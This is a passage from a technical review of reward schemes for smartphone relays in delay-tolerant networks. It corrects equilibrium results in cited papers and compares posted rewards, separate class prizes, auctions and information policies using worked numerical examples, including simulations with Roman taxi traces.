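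The simulation has 20 relays in each class, and the reported thresholds are 26 and 28. These make sense only as totals across both classes, because neither class has that many relays. Class 1 breaks even when 25 relays are active overall (the reported 26 appears to be a slip), and class 2 when 28 are.

### When both classes mix

In a fully mixed equilibrium, every relay in both classes is active some of the time. In Proposition 8, Sidi and colleagues state that there is exactly one such equilibrium. They correctly say that the two classes are equally active if their cost-reward ratios are equal. If the ratios differ, the class with the smaller reward relative to its cost is more active, although they state the reverse.

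Suppose there are two phones, one old and one new. A phone that is active alone always wins the reward, and when both are active, each wins half the time. The old phone has a cost of 2 and a reward of 2.50, so its cost-to-reward ratio is 0.8. The new phone has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1.67, so its ratio is 0.6 and its reward is higher relative to its cost.

If the new phone is active with probability p2, the old phone wins with probability 1 − p2/2. For the old phone to be indifferent, this must equal its ratio:

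1 − p2/2 = 0.8, and therefore p2 = 0.4.

For the new phone to be indifferent, the old phone's probability p1 must satisfy

1 − p1/2 = 0.6, and therefore p1 = 0.8.

The old phone is active twice as often as the new one, even though it gains less from relaying. Relaying is worthwhile for the old phone only if it has a better chance of winning, and in a mixed equilibrium that requires the new phone to be less active. Diekmann showed that the volunteer's dilemma has the same odd property when costs are unequal.

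The argument extends to larger classes. Pick one relay from each class, and let C0 be the average chance that either of them wins if it is active and the other is silent. Let C1 be the same chance if both are active. C0 is greater than C1, because an extra competitor always hurts. The indifference conditions are

(1 − p2)C0 + p2C1 = c1/r1 for the relay from class 1, and

(1 − p1)C0 + p1C1 = c2/r2 for the relay from class 2.

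Subtracting one from the other gives

(p1 − p2)(C0 − C1) = c1/r1 − c2/r2.

Since C0 − C1 is positive, the class with the higher ratio must have the higher probability of being active. Sidi and colleagues put a minus sign between the two terms on the left of each indifference condition, which reverses the result. The sign must be a plus because each condition averages over the other relay's two possible actions. With the minus sign, the new phone in the two-phone example would have to be active with probability 1.2.

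Their sums also omit the relay itself when counting active relays, so a relay with no active competitors would win with probability P(0), which is undefined. The effect is small in a large network. In the simulation described below, Sidi and colleagues report that each of 40 relays with equal ratios is active with probability 0.78. The calculation gives 0.775 without the relay itself and 0.75 with it. They also report an average of 30 active relays, which fits 0.75 better, since a probability of 0.78 would give about 31.

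Under the corrected equations, raising one phone's reward changes how often the other phone is active, which is awkward for a designer. If the source raises the old phone's reward from 2.50 to 3, the old phone is still active with probability 0.8, because that probability depends only on the new phone's ratio. The new phone's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.67, so the message arrives more often.

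As the old phone's reward approaches 4, the new phone's probability of being active approaches 1. Above 4, the old phone covers its cost even when it competes with the new phone, so it is always active and the new phone stays silent. A tiny increase in the reward past 4 therefore takes the new phone from almost always active to always silent.

*Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (2019) describes a similar jump for two firms deciding whether to buy a dataset. In the mixed equilibrium, both firms become more likely to buy as the price rises, until the price crosses a threshold and neither buys. The smaller firm buys more often than the larger one. The incentives differ from those in the relay game, because a firm has more reason to buy if its rival might, whereas a relay has less reason to be active if its competitor is. But in both games, small changes in price near the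 threshold have large effects that someone observing the mixed equilibrium would not expect.

With several phones in each class, raising a class's reward can make its phones less active. At rewards of 11.90 for old phones and 5.95 for new ones, each of the ten phones is active with probability 0.40. If the source raises the old phones' reward by 5 per cent to 12.50, their probability falls to 0.21 and the new phones' rises to 0.63. The new phones have to be more active to keep the old phones indifferent at the higher reward. This also makes being active less worthwhile for the new phones, so the old phones have to be less active to keep the new phones indifferent.

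Owners seem unlikely to behave this way. Someone offered more for relaying will presumably relay more, which would move the phones away from the mixed equilibrium. The two-phone example also has two pure equilibria, in each of which one phone is always active and the other never is. If the old phone's owner responds to the raise by relaying with probability slightly above 0.8, the new phone does best to stop, and the old phone then does best to be active all the time. A designer should therefore be wary of using a small difference in rewards to fine-tune how two mixing classes share the work.

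### How close the rewards must be

Full mixing also requires the two ratios to be close together. Their difference equals (p1 − p2)(C0 − C1), and the two probabilities differ by less than 1, so the ratios must differ by less than C0 − C1. This bound is the effect of one extra competitor, which is tiny in a large network.

For the ten phones, with the new phones' reward at 5.95, full mixing is possible if the old phones' reward is between about 10.94 and 13.15. This range runs from 8 per cent below the proportional reward of 11.90 to 11 per cent above it. Other outcomes are also possible in this range. At 11.90, for example, the old phones can stay silent while the new phones are each active about 86 per cent of the time, or the other way round.

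The range is much narrower for the 40 relays that Sidi and colleagues simulate. Each class has 20 relays, with a cost per message of 0.008 in class 1 and 0.005 in class 2. If r2 is 0.14, the proportional reward for class 1 is 0.224, and full mixing is possible only if r1 is between about 0.219 and 0.229. The source would have to get the relative costs right to within roughly 2 per cent, and owners' habits alone could easily shift costs by more than that.

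This explains a simulation that seems to support the paper's Proposition 8. The rewards were r1 = 0.2 and r2 = 0.14, and after the relays learned, class 2, which was better paid relative to its cost, was more active. The paper describes this result as learning the fully mixed strategy. But the cost-to-reward ratios are 0.0400 and 0.0357, a difference of 0.0043. With about 27 relays active, one more competitor lowers a relay's chance of winning from 1/27 to 1/28, or by 0.0013. The difference between the ratios is more than three times that, which is too large for any fully mixed equilibrium.

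These rewards produce an equilibrium in which only class 1 mixes. All 20 class 2 relays are always active, and each class 1 relay is active about 22 per cent of the time. A class 1 relay then breaks even, while a class 2 relay makes a profit of about 16 per cent of its cost, so it has no reason to be silent. The better-paid class is more active because it fills up first, as in the pure equilibria. On average, 24.3 relays are active. Sidi and colleagues report between 26 and 28, possibly because their learning rule is only guaranteed to reach an approximate equilibrium.

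Their other simulation uses rewards of 0.24 and 0.15, which are exactly proportional to cost, and both classes settle on the same probability. Proportional rewards therefore work when the aim is equal activity. They do not let strong devices do somewhat more of the work and weak devices somewhat less, which was their stated reason for having classes. In a common race, if a designer moves the rewards far enough apart to be safely outside the mixing range, one class is always active or one is never active.

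### A prize for each class

The source can avoid these problems by running two separate races, as the proof of Proposition 6 assumes. It offers one prize to the first old phone to deliver and another to the first new phone. An old phone then competes only with other old phones, so its chance of winning depends on how many of them are active.

The source gets exactly one active old phone and three active new ones if it sets the old phones' prize between 7.57 and 8.72 and the new phones' prize between 4.99 and 5.66, for example at 8.10 and 5.30. With these example prizes, the source sometimes pays twice for one message, but its average payment is only about 5.33, slightly above the relays' total cost of 5. In a common race with the same four active phones and rewards of 11.90 and 5.95, it would pay 5.26.

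Separate prizes also make mixed equilibria respond to rewards as expected. With prizes of 9.35 and 4.67, every phone is active with probability 0.40, as in the common race with proportional rewards. If the source then raises the old phones' prize by 5 per cent, their probability rises to 0.49 and the new phones' does not change. With separate prizes and classes of equal size, the better-paid class is more active, as stated in Proposition 8.

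The source can now also give each class a different share of the work. When every phone is active 40 per cent of the time, an old phone spends an average of 0.8 per message and a new phone 0.4. With prizes of 8.71 for old phones and 5.01 for new ones, old phones are active 27 per cent of the time and new phones 53 per cent, so each phone spends an average of 0.53 per message. This is close to what Sidi and colleagues seem to mean by fairness in energy consumption, which their common race cannot reliably produce.

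One practical drawback is that the destination has to keep recording arrivals after it has the message, to identify the first phone in each class. Another is that the source pays for a second copy it does not need, and its largest possible payment for a message rises from 11.90 to 13.72 in the equal-burden example.

A quota would also fix the problem. The source could let only one old phone and three new phones register for each message, and pay only those phones. It could then use a common race, and set the rewards high enough that every registered phone wants to take part. But registration, like a rota, requires a current list of phones.

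### Cheap work or shared work

Even with a reliable way to divide the work, the source has to decide how much sharing to pay for. The table compares arrangements for the ten phones. Where phones mix, the cost and payment figures are averages.

| Arrangement | Rewards (old, new) | Time active (old, new) | Total cost | Chance of delivery | Source's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four new phones, taking turns | 5.95, 5.95 | 0%, 80% | 4.00 | 0.707 | 4.21 |
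| Separate prizes, equal burden | 8.71, 5.01 | 27%, 53% | 5.33 | 0.675 | 5.33 |
| One race, all mix | 11.90, 5.95 | 40%, 40% | 6.00 | 0.673 | 6.00 |
| One race, all mix, more reliable delivery | 12.37, 6.18 | 44%, 44% | 6.56 | 0.707 | 6.56 |
| Rota of all ten phones | 11.90, 5.95 | 40%, 40% | 6.00 | 0.707 | 6.31 |

A single reward of 5.95 for everyone meets the delivery target at the lowest total cost, 4, and uses only new phones. Sharing the work equally by mixing raises the total cost to 6.56 for the same chance of delivery. Most of the increase comes from using old phones, which raises the average cost of an active phone from 1 to 1.5. The rest comes from the 9 per cent extra effort that mixing requires. A rota avoids this extra effort but still uses old phones.

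Owners of old phones gain little from being included. As with identical phones, every owner's expected payoff is zero under mixing, so the source pays over 50 per cent more per message and nobody is better off. With the rota, an old phone gains about 0.04 per message on average and a new phone about 0.02, because the rewards exceed what four active phones need to break even.

The case for sharing has to rest on something these payoffs leave out. A phone's cost may rise as its battery runs down, so a new phone that has carried messages all afternoon may by evening have as high a cost as an old one. But a uniform reward already deals with part of this, because phones whose costs have risen drop out and others with lower costs can take their place. The new phones might also all leave early or gather in one part of the field. The source might then need some old phones to be active for reliability,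 but the model gives no way to calculate how many, because it assumes that every phone moves in the same way and stays to the end.

If owners think that everyone who uses the network should carry some of its messages, the source can treat equal work as a requirement and pay for it. Equal work can mean equal time or equal burden. Equal time costs 6.00 per message when all ten phones mix, while equal burden costs 5.33 with almost the same chance of delivery. Equal burden also requires less relaying from the phones that relaying burdens most.

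Every arrangement that shares work between the classes requires the source to know which phones are old. With a uniform reward of 5.95, the source can make everyone the same offer and let the owners of old phones turn it down. Once it offers old phones 11.90, the owner of a new phone has a reason to claim that the phone's battery is worn out. With four phones active, that claim would raise the new phone's expected gain per message from 0.05 to 1.10.

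## Relays whose costs the source cannot see

Device classes would be a poor guide to cost even if no owner lied about them. Chahin and colleagues point out that two people with the same model of phone may drain their batteries at very different rates. In their third setting, each relay knows its own cost of being active, but the source and the other relays know only the distribution of costs, F, where F(c) is the chance that a relay's cost is c or less.

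Suppose each of the ten phones has its own cost, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The average cost is 1, as it was for identical phones, and F(c) = c/2. The target is still four active phones, and the source makes every phone the same winner-only offer.

### The threshold

Active phones all have the same chance of winning, so a phone with a lower cost gains more from being active. If being active is worthwhile for a phone with a cost of 0.7, it is also worthwhile for any phone with a lower cost. Each owner therefore needs only a cut-off, c*, and is active when the phone's cost is below it.

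The cut-off has to be consistent with itself. If the other nine phones use c*, each of them is active with probability F(c*), and together they determine the average chance, S(c*), that a tenth active phone wins the reward. A phone whose cost is exactly c* must be indifferent, so

r × S(c*) = c*.

As the threshold c* rises, the left side falls because more competitors enter, and the right side rises. The two sides are therefore equal at only one value of c*, which is how Chahin and colleagues prove that the threshold is unique.

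Every active phone has the same chance of winning, so each expects to receive c* on average, whatever its own cost. On average NF(c*) phones are active. If D is the chance of delivery, the source's average payment is

rD = N × F(c*) × c*.

This is the formula for identical relays that mix, with the threshold in place of the common cost. To have four phones active on average, F(c*) must be 0.4, so c* is 0.8. The chance of delivery is 0.673, the same as when identical phones mixed, and the reward is about 4.76.

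### Why the average cost is the wrong guide

Chahin and colleagues instead have the source use only the mean cost, μ, and choose the reward r so that rP(m) = μ. For the ten phones this gives a reward of 5.66, the same as if every phone had a cost of 1. At that reward the threshold rises to 0.90, about 4.5 phones are active on average, and the source pays 4.07 per message instead of 3.20.

The reward has to attract the highest-cost relay that the source needs, and that relay's cost may be far from the mean. If the source needs only four of ten phones, the reward doesn't have to attract those with high costs, so the mean is too high. For a target of seven, the mean is too low, because the source needs a reward of about 11.3 and the rule gives 7.9, which activates only 5.6 phones on average.

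The paper's example has forty relays and a target of twenty. The mean cost per message is 0.5, and delivery is almost certain, so each active relay wins the reward about one time in twenty. The rule therefore sets the reward at 10. Chahin and colleagues then read a threshold of 0.38 per message off a graph and conclude that a reward of 7.6 would have been enough.

That is correct only if half the relays have a cost of 0.38 or less, which could happen if a few very expensive relays pulled the mean above the median. But if costs were uniform between 0 and 1, a reward of 10 would be exactly right, and 7.6 would activate only about seventeen relays. The example shows that the mean can mislead, but the 24 per cent saving depends on a cost distribution that the paper does not give.

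The mean cost is the right guide when users do not know even their own costs. Duan, Kubo and colleagues (2014), in *Motivating Smartphone Collaboration in Data Acquisition and Distributed Computing*, study a company that wants at least a certain number of phone users to share data, for example to build a live traffic map. The company announces a total reward, which the participants split equally, and the project goes ahead only if enough users join. Users may not know their own costs if, for example, they cannot judge what a loss of privacy will mean for them. They then all decide based on the mean cost, so the company offers that mean times the number of users it needs. When users do know their costs, they join only if their cost is below a threshold, as the relays do. With 100 users, a target of 40 and costs uniform between 0 and 4, a total reward of 100 leads about 50 people to join, those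 with costs below 2.

Duan and colleagues also find that the company may gain when costs vary more. The same can happen with the ten phones. If every phone's cost were exactly 1, the source would pay 4.00 per message for an average of four active phones. It pays 3.60 when costs range from 0.5 to 1.5, and 3.20 when they range from 0 to 2, because a wider spread makes the cheapest phones cheaper. For an average of seven active phones, however, going from identical costs to the 0-to-2 range raises the payment from 7.00 to 9.80.

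### Information rent

At a reward of 4.76, the source pays an average of 3.20 per message. An average of four phones are active, each with a cost between 0 and 0.8, so their average total cost is 1.60. The other 1.60 is profit for their owners.

Economists call this profit information rent, because owners earn it by knowing their costs when the source does not. A phone with a cost of 0.3 expects to receive 0.8 for being active and gains 0.5. The source would offer that phone only 0.35 if it could tell which one it was. If the source asked owners for their costs, this phone's owner would do best to name a figure just under 0.8.

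Better questions cannot remove the rent altogether. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, a 2012 paper on buying personal data, gives the general condition for getting sellers to report their costs truthfully. Each seller's expected payment must equal its cost times its chance of being chosen, plus a rent equal to the sum of its chances of being chosen at every higher cost it could have claimed. Under the threshold rule, a phone with a cost of 0.3 could have claimed any cost up to 0.8 and still been active, so its rent is 0.5.

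### An auction instead of a posted reward

The source could also run a sealed-bid auction, in which each phone submits a bid without seeing the others. The source picks the four lowest bidders and pays each of them the fifth-lowest bid.

Suppose the ten costs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9, and every owner bids the true cost. The four cheapest phones win, and each receives 0.9. If the owner of the phone with a cost of 0.7 bid 0.85 instead, the price would still be 0.9, because another phone's bid sets it. If that owner bid above 0.9, the phone would not win and the owner would miss a profit of 0.2. The owner of the phone with a cost of 0.9 could win by bidding below 0.7, but would then receive only 0.7 and lose 0.2. No owner can do better than bid the true cost, because a bid affects only whether a phone wins and not the price it receives. *TRUST-SC* (2026) applies the same principle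 to an auction that matches people who need local tasks done with people who will do them. The auction uses a uniform clearing price, which participants cannot move in their favour by misreporting their values.

The auction always activates exactly four phones. With costs uniform between 0 and 2, the fifth-lowest of ten averages 0.91, so the source pays about 3.64 per message. To deliver just as often with a posted reward, the source must offer 5.41, which activates 4.37 phones on average and costs the source an average of 3.82 per message. The table compares these payments with what the source would pay if it knew more or if the owners knew less. The chance of delivery is 0.707 in every row.

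| What the source does | Average number active | Average payment | Relays' average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all costs, pays the four cheapest their own cost | 4 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Knows all costs, pays the four cheapest equally | 4 | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Runs the sealed-bid auction | 4 | 3.64 | 1.82 |
| Posts a reward of 5.41 | 4.37 | 3.82 | 1.91 |
| Posts a reward of 5.66 when owners do not know their own costs | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

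The last row seems to conflict with a theorem of Duan and colleagues, which states that the company earns least when users know their own costs but the company does not. The theorem does not always hold, even in their own model. Suppose the company needs one participant out of ten, the participant is worth 1.5 to it, and costs are uniform between 0 and 2. If nobody knows any costs, the company offers 1 and earns 0.50. If only the users know their costs, the company can offer 0.50 and earn about 0.78 on average, because somebody with a very low cost will usually accept.

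The auction saves the source only about 5 per cent over the posted reward. Its larger advantage is that the source does not need to know F. *OMG*, a 2013 paper on paying phone users for sensor data, notes that fixed-reward designs assume that the costs, or at least their distribution, are known. If costs actually ranged from 0 to 3, the posted reward of 5.41 would activate only 3.3 phones on average, and delivery would fall to 60 per cent. The auction would still activate four phones, but at a higher price.

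The auction also has weaknesses that the posted reward does not. It pays phones for being active, which the source cannot observe. The source can avoid this by turning the price into a prize for the first of the four winners to deliver. If the fifth-lowest bid is 0.9, a prize of 0.9/P(4), or 5.09, gives each winner 0.9 on average and pays nothing to phones that stay silent. An owner of two phones could also bid high with one to raise the price for the other. And if costs stay the same from one message to the next, the source learns from a truthful bid of 0.1 that the phone would work for very little. Owners will bid truthfully only if they trust the source not to use that against them later.

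### What an auction needs from the network

*Relay Incentive Mechanisms Using Wireless Power Transfer in Non-Cooperative Networks* (2024) describes an auction in which the source compensates its relay with energy sent by radio. The source broadcasts a request, the candidates reply with bids, and the source broadcasts the winner and its reward. Relaying begins only after the winner acknowledges. This exchange is quick if everyone stays in radio range, but phones in a delay-tolerant network move out of range.

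In the ten-phone example, a phone meets the source only once on average while the message is useful. In an auction, it could hear the request and bid at one meeting, but it would need a second meeting to learn whether it had won. Even if the auction closed immediately, a winner collecting the message at that second meeting would have only an 8 per cent chance of delivering it in time, compared with 26 per cent under a posted reward. The source can attach a posted reward to the message, and the phone can compare the reward with its own cost without replying.

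Auctions for phone relays therefore tend to assume a base station. *RAIM*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, assumes that every phone is within range of one. The phones send it their bids, and the company that owns the content picks a few phones as helpers, which pass the content on by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth when their owners meet other people. The base station sends the content directly to anyone still waiting at the deadline. This might suit a festival, where an overloaded base station could still carry a few bytes of bids even if it had no capacity for video.

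A base station can also supply information about the relays' quality, which matters when they are not equally good. *Beyond the VCG Mechanism* (MVS, Pancholi and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the base station knows the strength of every radio link but not how much battery each relay has left. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms are the standard family of truthful auctions, which includes the fifth-lowest-bid rule. In the paper's simulations, these auctions can choose relays that cause heavy interference or deliver low data rates. The paper's alternatives also make truthful reporting the best choice, and perform better on those measures.

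### Behaviour that only looks random

Hidden costs also give a more natural account of mixed equilibria, because they explain how owners' choices can look random without anyone tossing a coin. It is hard to believe that an owner would decide whether to relay by tossing a coin, especially when the equilibrium leaves the owner indifferent. In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, Harsanyi (1973) showed that if each player's payoffs vary slightly in a way that only that player can see, each player can make a definite choice that looks random to the others. As the variation shrinks, the frequency of each choice approaches its probability in the mixed equilibrium, a result called purification.

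The table shows this for the ten phones at a reward of 5.95, with costs that vary around 1.

| Range of costs | Chance that a given phone is active |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Exactly 1, with phones mixing | 0.40 |

Whether this spreads the work depends on how often a phone's cost changes. Suppose it changes with every message, because a phone may be charging during one and nearly flat during the next. At a reward of 4.76, every phone is then active 40 per cent of the time in the long run, and only when its cost is low. Each owner gains 0.16 per message on average, whereas owners of identical phones gain nothing by mixing. This would be the best outcome for a designer who cared about equal work, and it would need no rota.

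But if an old battery or a heavy user keeps a phone's cost high all weekend, the threshold never shifts the work to other phones. With costs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on, the same four phones carry every message and the other six carry none. The source still cannot predict which phones will be active, but the costs, once fixed, fully determine the outcome. Errors in the number of relays also persist. There is a 38 per cent chance that fewer than four phones have costs below 0.8, in which case every message would have too few relays.

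An auction has the same problem. In *Sell Your Experiences*, Lee and Hoh (2009) consider a company that repeatedly buys sensor readings from the lowest bidders and pays them what they bid. The same low bidders keep winning, and the others eventually leave. The winners then face less competition and raise their bids. Under the fifth-lowest-bid rule, if all six losing phones quit, the source would have no fifth bid to set the price.

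Their remedy is to give a credit to every user who loses. The credit makes the user's next bid count as lower when the company picks winners, but does not reduce the payment. It grows with each loss and returns to zero after a win, so even an expensive phone will win eventually if its owner keeps bidding. In their experiments, this kept the same number of participants for over 60 per cent less than paying randomly chosen users a fixed price. Much of that saving presumably comes from choosing cheaper users, and the credits reduce it by sometimes selecting more expensive ones. If the credits made all ten phones take equal turns, the relays' total cost per message would rise from 1.6 to 4.

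## Relays met one at a time: what to promise and what to tell them

An auction is slow in a delay-tolerant network because each phone has to meet the source twice. The source can avoid the second meeting by making each phone an offer when they first meet, at a price that suits that phone at that moment. *Modeling Rewards and Incentive Mechanisms for Delay Tolerant Networks* (Brun, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2014) works out such a scheme for two relays. The journal version, *On the Design of a Reward-Based Incentive Mechanism for Delay Tolerant Networks* (Seregina, Brun and colleagues, 2017), proves its main result under weaker assumptions. *Incentive-rewarding mechanisms to stimulate participation in heterogeneous DTNs* (El-Azouzi, El Ouadrhiri and colleagues, 2017) extends the scheme to relays that move in different ways.

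Recruiting at the moment of meeting can also make better use of each relay. In the earlier example of ten phones, any two devices meet once on average before the message expires. Four phones that commit in advance deliver 71 per cent of messages, because some of them meet the source late or never. If all ten are open to offers and the source gives copies to the first four it meets, 93 per cent arrive in time. With only two copies, 81 per cent do.

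This advantage depends on what drains the battery. Brun and colleagues count the costs of receiving, storing and delivering a message, but not the cost of keeping a radio on to hear offers. If listening drains the battery as much as carrying a message does, all ten phones lose that charge and the saving disappears.

### A promise that just covers the cost

As before, only the first relay to deliver gets paid. Relay i has a cost C_i for receiving the message and carrying it until it meets the destination. It has a further cost c_d for handing the message over, but only if it arrives first. If it estimates its chance of winning at p_i, it breaks even when

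p_i × (R_i − c_d) = C_i, and therefore R_i = c_d + C_i/p_i.

The source promises exactly the amount a relay needs. For a relay with a carrying cost of 1, a delivery cost of 0.5 and a one-in-four chance of winning, that amount is 4.50.

El-Azouzi and colleagues suggest paying with an electronic cheque that only the destination can decrypt. The winning relay delivers the cheque with the message and gets the cheque back decrypted. The source is not notified, so it may go on recruiting relays after the message has arrived.

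Brun and colleagues calculate the chances for two identical relays that meet the source at an average rate λ and the destination at a rate μ. If the second relay collects its copy a time v after the first, the first has still not delivered with probability e^(−μv). The two then have equal chances, so the second relay wins with probability e^(−μv)/2. The first relay has a rival only if the second meets the source before the first delivers, which has probability λ/(λ + μ). Its own chance of winning is therefore

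1 − λ/(2(λ + μ)).

This is 3/4 if relays meet the source and the destination equally often, and 2/3 if they meet the source twice as often.

### Four information policies

A relay's estimate depends on what the source tells it about earlier copies. El-Azouzi and colleagues compare four policies. Under all of them, a relay knows when it met the source and how often every relay tends to meet the source and the destination.

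| Policy | What the relay learns about earlier copies | What leads it to ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | How many there are, who has them and since when | Rivals with a long head start |
| Number and identities | How many there are and who has them | Rivals that often meet the destination |
| Number only | How many there are | A large number of copies |
| No information | Nothing | A late meeting with the source |

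Giving relays full information raises the promises made to latecomers, because they learn that they are behind. Early relays are promised more when relays are told nothing, since a relay that does not know it is first accounts for rivals that do not exist.

A rival's identity matters only when relays differ. Suppose two phones have just collected copies, and carrying one costs 1. A phone whose rival meets the destination three times as often has a one in four chance of winning and needs a promise of 4. If the rival meets the destination a third as often, the phone's chance is three in four and it needs only 1.33. A phone told that it has one rival, but not which of these two, would estimate its chance at one half and need 2. Identifying the rival therefore raises the promise needed by a phone with a strong rival and lowers it for a phone with a weak one.

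### Why the source pays the same on average

None of this changes the source's average bill. Theorem 2 of El-Azouzi and colleagues states that under each of the four policies, the expected payment per message is

c_d + C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N.

For example, suppose two relays each have a carrying cost of 1 and no delivery cost. The first to meet the source wins two thirds of the time, the other wins one third, and neither can tell how old the message is. If the source tells them their positions, they need promised rewards of 1.50 and 3, respectively. The source then pays 1.50 two thirds of the time and 3 one third of the time, an average of 2. If it tells them nothing, each estimates its chance of winning at one half and needs a promise of 2, so the source always pays 2.

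Silence shifts money from the late relay to the early one. For a cost of 1, the early relay has an expected income of 1.33 and the late relay 0.67. But each relay is early as often as it is late, so both break even over many messages.

The general proof takes several pages of integrals, but there is a shorter argument. If a relay's estimate p_i is correct, it wins on a fraction p_i of the occasions when it has the same information, and each win brings C_i/p_i on top of the delivery cost c_d. Its average income from carrying is therefore C_i, whatever the information was. Only one relay delivers each message, so the source pays c_d once per message.

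The source pays for some copies that turn out to be useless. If relays meet the source and the destination equally often, then half the time the first of two relays has already delivered its copy when the second collects one. The source still pays for the second copy, because the second relay allows for this risk when it estimates its chance of winning.

The theorem also covers only the average payment. Suppose relays meet the destination once an hour on average and, under full information, the source meets one relay three hours after its rival. The later relay has a 2.5 per cent chance of winning, so it needs a promise of about 40 times its carrying cost. With two relays that meet the destination at least as often as they meet the source, the variance of the payment is infinite. A source with a limited budget could not honour every such promise, and would do better to turn very late relays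 away.

### Telling different relays different things

The theorem applies only if the source follows the same information policy with every relay. Brun and colleagues show that the source can pay less if it decides at each meeting what to reveal. It should always tell the first relay that it is first, because the relay will then rate its chances higher and accept a smaller promised reward. Telling the second relay nothing never costs more than telling it only that it is second. Giving it full information sometimes costs even less, depending on when the two relays arrived.

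Suppose each relay meets the source and the destination once an hour on average, and carrying the message costs 1. A relay that arrives after 96 minutes and is told nothing about its rival will suspect that the rival left long ago, so it needs a promised reward of 3.20. If the rival actually left after 90 minutes, telling the second relay lowers the reward it needs to 2.21. If the rival left after 6 minutes, telling it would raise that reward to 8.96, so the source should say nothing.

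The best policy uses thresholds. In this example, if the first relay left within about 51 minutes, the source should tell the second nothing, however late it arrives. If the first left after 90 minutes, the source should reveal everything to the second if it arrives within the next 89 minutes, and nothing if it arrives later.

With this policy, the source pays about 1.60 on average instead of 2. Brun and colleagues prove that the saving can never exceed half. In their numerical results, the saving is largest when relays seldom meet the source, because the second relay then usually arrives far too late to win but does not know it.

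This saving comes at the expense of the second relay, which earns 0.60 on average but incurs a cost of 1. Brun and colleagues call their relays naive because a relay that is told nothing assumes the source tells no relay anything. They acknowledge that a relay that knew the policy would ask for more, and leave its response to future work.

The short argument for Theorem 2 shows that the source gains nothing by choosing what to tell relays that fully understand its policy. In the two-relay example without clocks, the source tells the first relay its position, promises it 1.50, and says nothing to the second. A naive second relay accepts 2, and the average payment falls to 1.67. But a relay that knows the policy infers from the silence that it is second and asks for 3, which brings the average payment back to 2. The same holds for any policy, however complicated, as long as relays correctly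 estimate their chances from what they hear or don't hear. The source can gain only from relays that misjudge their chances, and owners who relay often would eventually notice that they were losing money.

### Simulated relays and Roman taxis

El-Azouzi and colleagues tested the formula in three ways, each time calculating the promises as if the times between contacts were exponential. They first simulated over a year of movement in a square 2.5 kilometres across. Devices travelled to random points at random speeds, pausing between trips. Some moved at up to 50 kilometres an hour and paused for up to four hours, while others moved at walking pace with shorter pauses. The source sent a message every ten hours, and ten relays competed to deliver it. The average payment settled at the theoretical value under each policy, though more slowly when the source gave no information.

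In the second test, the ten relays' contact times followed four different kinds of distribution, only one of which was exponential. The average payment again approached the theoretical value.

For the third test, El-Azouzi and colleagues used the movements of about 320 taxis in Rome, recorded every seven seconds over 30 days in February 2014. They placed a source and a destination about 2.8 kilometres apart in the city centre, and counted a contact whenever a taxi came within 50 metres. They collected contact times for 16 taxis and report payments for ten, with one message every 24 hours. The contact times were clearly not exponential, but the average payment was close to the theoretical value.

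A source sometimes needs to know more than the mean time between contacts, although El-Azouzi and colleagues conclude that the mean is enough. A relay's carrying cost depends on how long it waits to meet the destination, and irregular contacts can make this wait much longer than the mean gap. Suppose a taxi passes the destination at nine one-hour intervals and then stays away for 91 hours. The mean gap is 10 hours, but most moments fall within the long gap, so a taxi that collects a message at a random time waits about 41 hours on average. A promise based on the mean gap would cover only about a quarter of that wait. The general model of El-Azouzi and colleagues uses the correct waiting time, so the error is only in the shortcut of using the mean gap.

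The taxi test also assumes that the drivers consent. It shows that the payment formula can work with realistic movement, but no driver carried a message or considered an offer. The model does not account for movement that changes with the time of day, which El-Azouzi and colleagues leave to later work.

### Stopping at the target number

In these models the source wants the fastest possible delivery, so it recruits every relay it meets. With ten relays that each have a carrying cost of 1, it pays 10 per message plus the delivery cost. To activate a target number, m, it can stop recruiting after m relays have accepted, which gives it exactly m without a rota or coordination among the relays. The theorem's argument still applies, so the average payment is the delivery cost plus the carrying costs of the relays it recruits.

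The relays have to know that recruiting will stop, or they would expect more rivals and ask for a higher reward. Suppose the source recruits the first four of ten identical phones for a message that does not expire. The phones meet the source and the destination equally often, cannot tell how old the message is, and have a carrying cost of 1 and no delivery cost.

| Order of recruitment | Chance of winning | Promise if the phone knows its place | Promise if it does not |
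|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.388 | 2.58 | 4.00 |
| Second | 0.288 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Third | 0.198 | 5.05 | 4.00 |
| Fourth | 0.126 | 7.94 | 4.00 |

The average payment is 4 either way. If the relays have no clocks, telling them nothing also makes every payment the same, which would help a source with a fixed budget for each message.

When relays differ, taking the first m that come along may be a poor choice. Of the ten Roman taxis, the one that met the source most often met the destination least often, so it would be the easiest to recruit but the slowest to deliver. In the earlier simulations, receiving a message cost 0.04, carrying it cost 0.01 per unit of time and delivering it cost 0.4. With those costs and exponential contact times, recruiting all ten taxis would cost the source about 3.60 per message, while recruiting only the four that met the destination most often would cost about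 1.44. However, the source might have to wait longer for those four to pass.

The source can also reduce the relays' effort by having them drop old copies. El-Azouzi and colleagues analyse relays that each drop the message after a random time. If dropping copies cuts the average carrying time by a fraction G, each relay fails to deliver with probability G, and all N fail with probability G^N. Halving the carrying time would lose 6 per cent of messages with four relays and 0.1 per cent with ten.

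A source that cannot tailor its promises could offer every relay the same reward and let the relays decide when to stop accepting. *Mean-field limit of the fixed-reward incentive mechanism in Delay Tolerant Networks*, by Nguyen, Brun and Prabhu, studies this for many relays and a source with many messages to send. The source tells relays nothing about existing copies. Relays accept each message for only a short time, which shrinks as the number of relays grows, so the average number of copies stays limited. If no relay drops its copy, a message fails only when no relay takes it. With an average of four takers, this happens 1.8 per cent of the time, but exactly four relays take the message only about 20 per cent of the time. The source can remove this variation by counting acceptances.

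Individual promises require the source to know much more. It needs to know each relay's costs, which owners may overstate. It also needs to know how often each relay meets the source and the destination, and the relays need the same information to check their chances. El-Azouzi and colleagues imagine a shared online database for this, which would suit taxis in a city better than phones at a festival with no signal.

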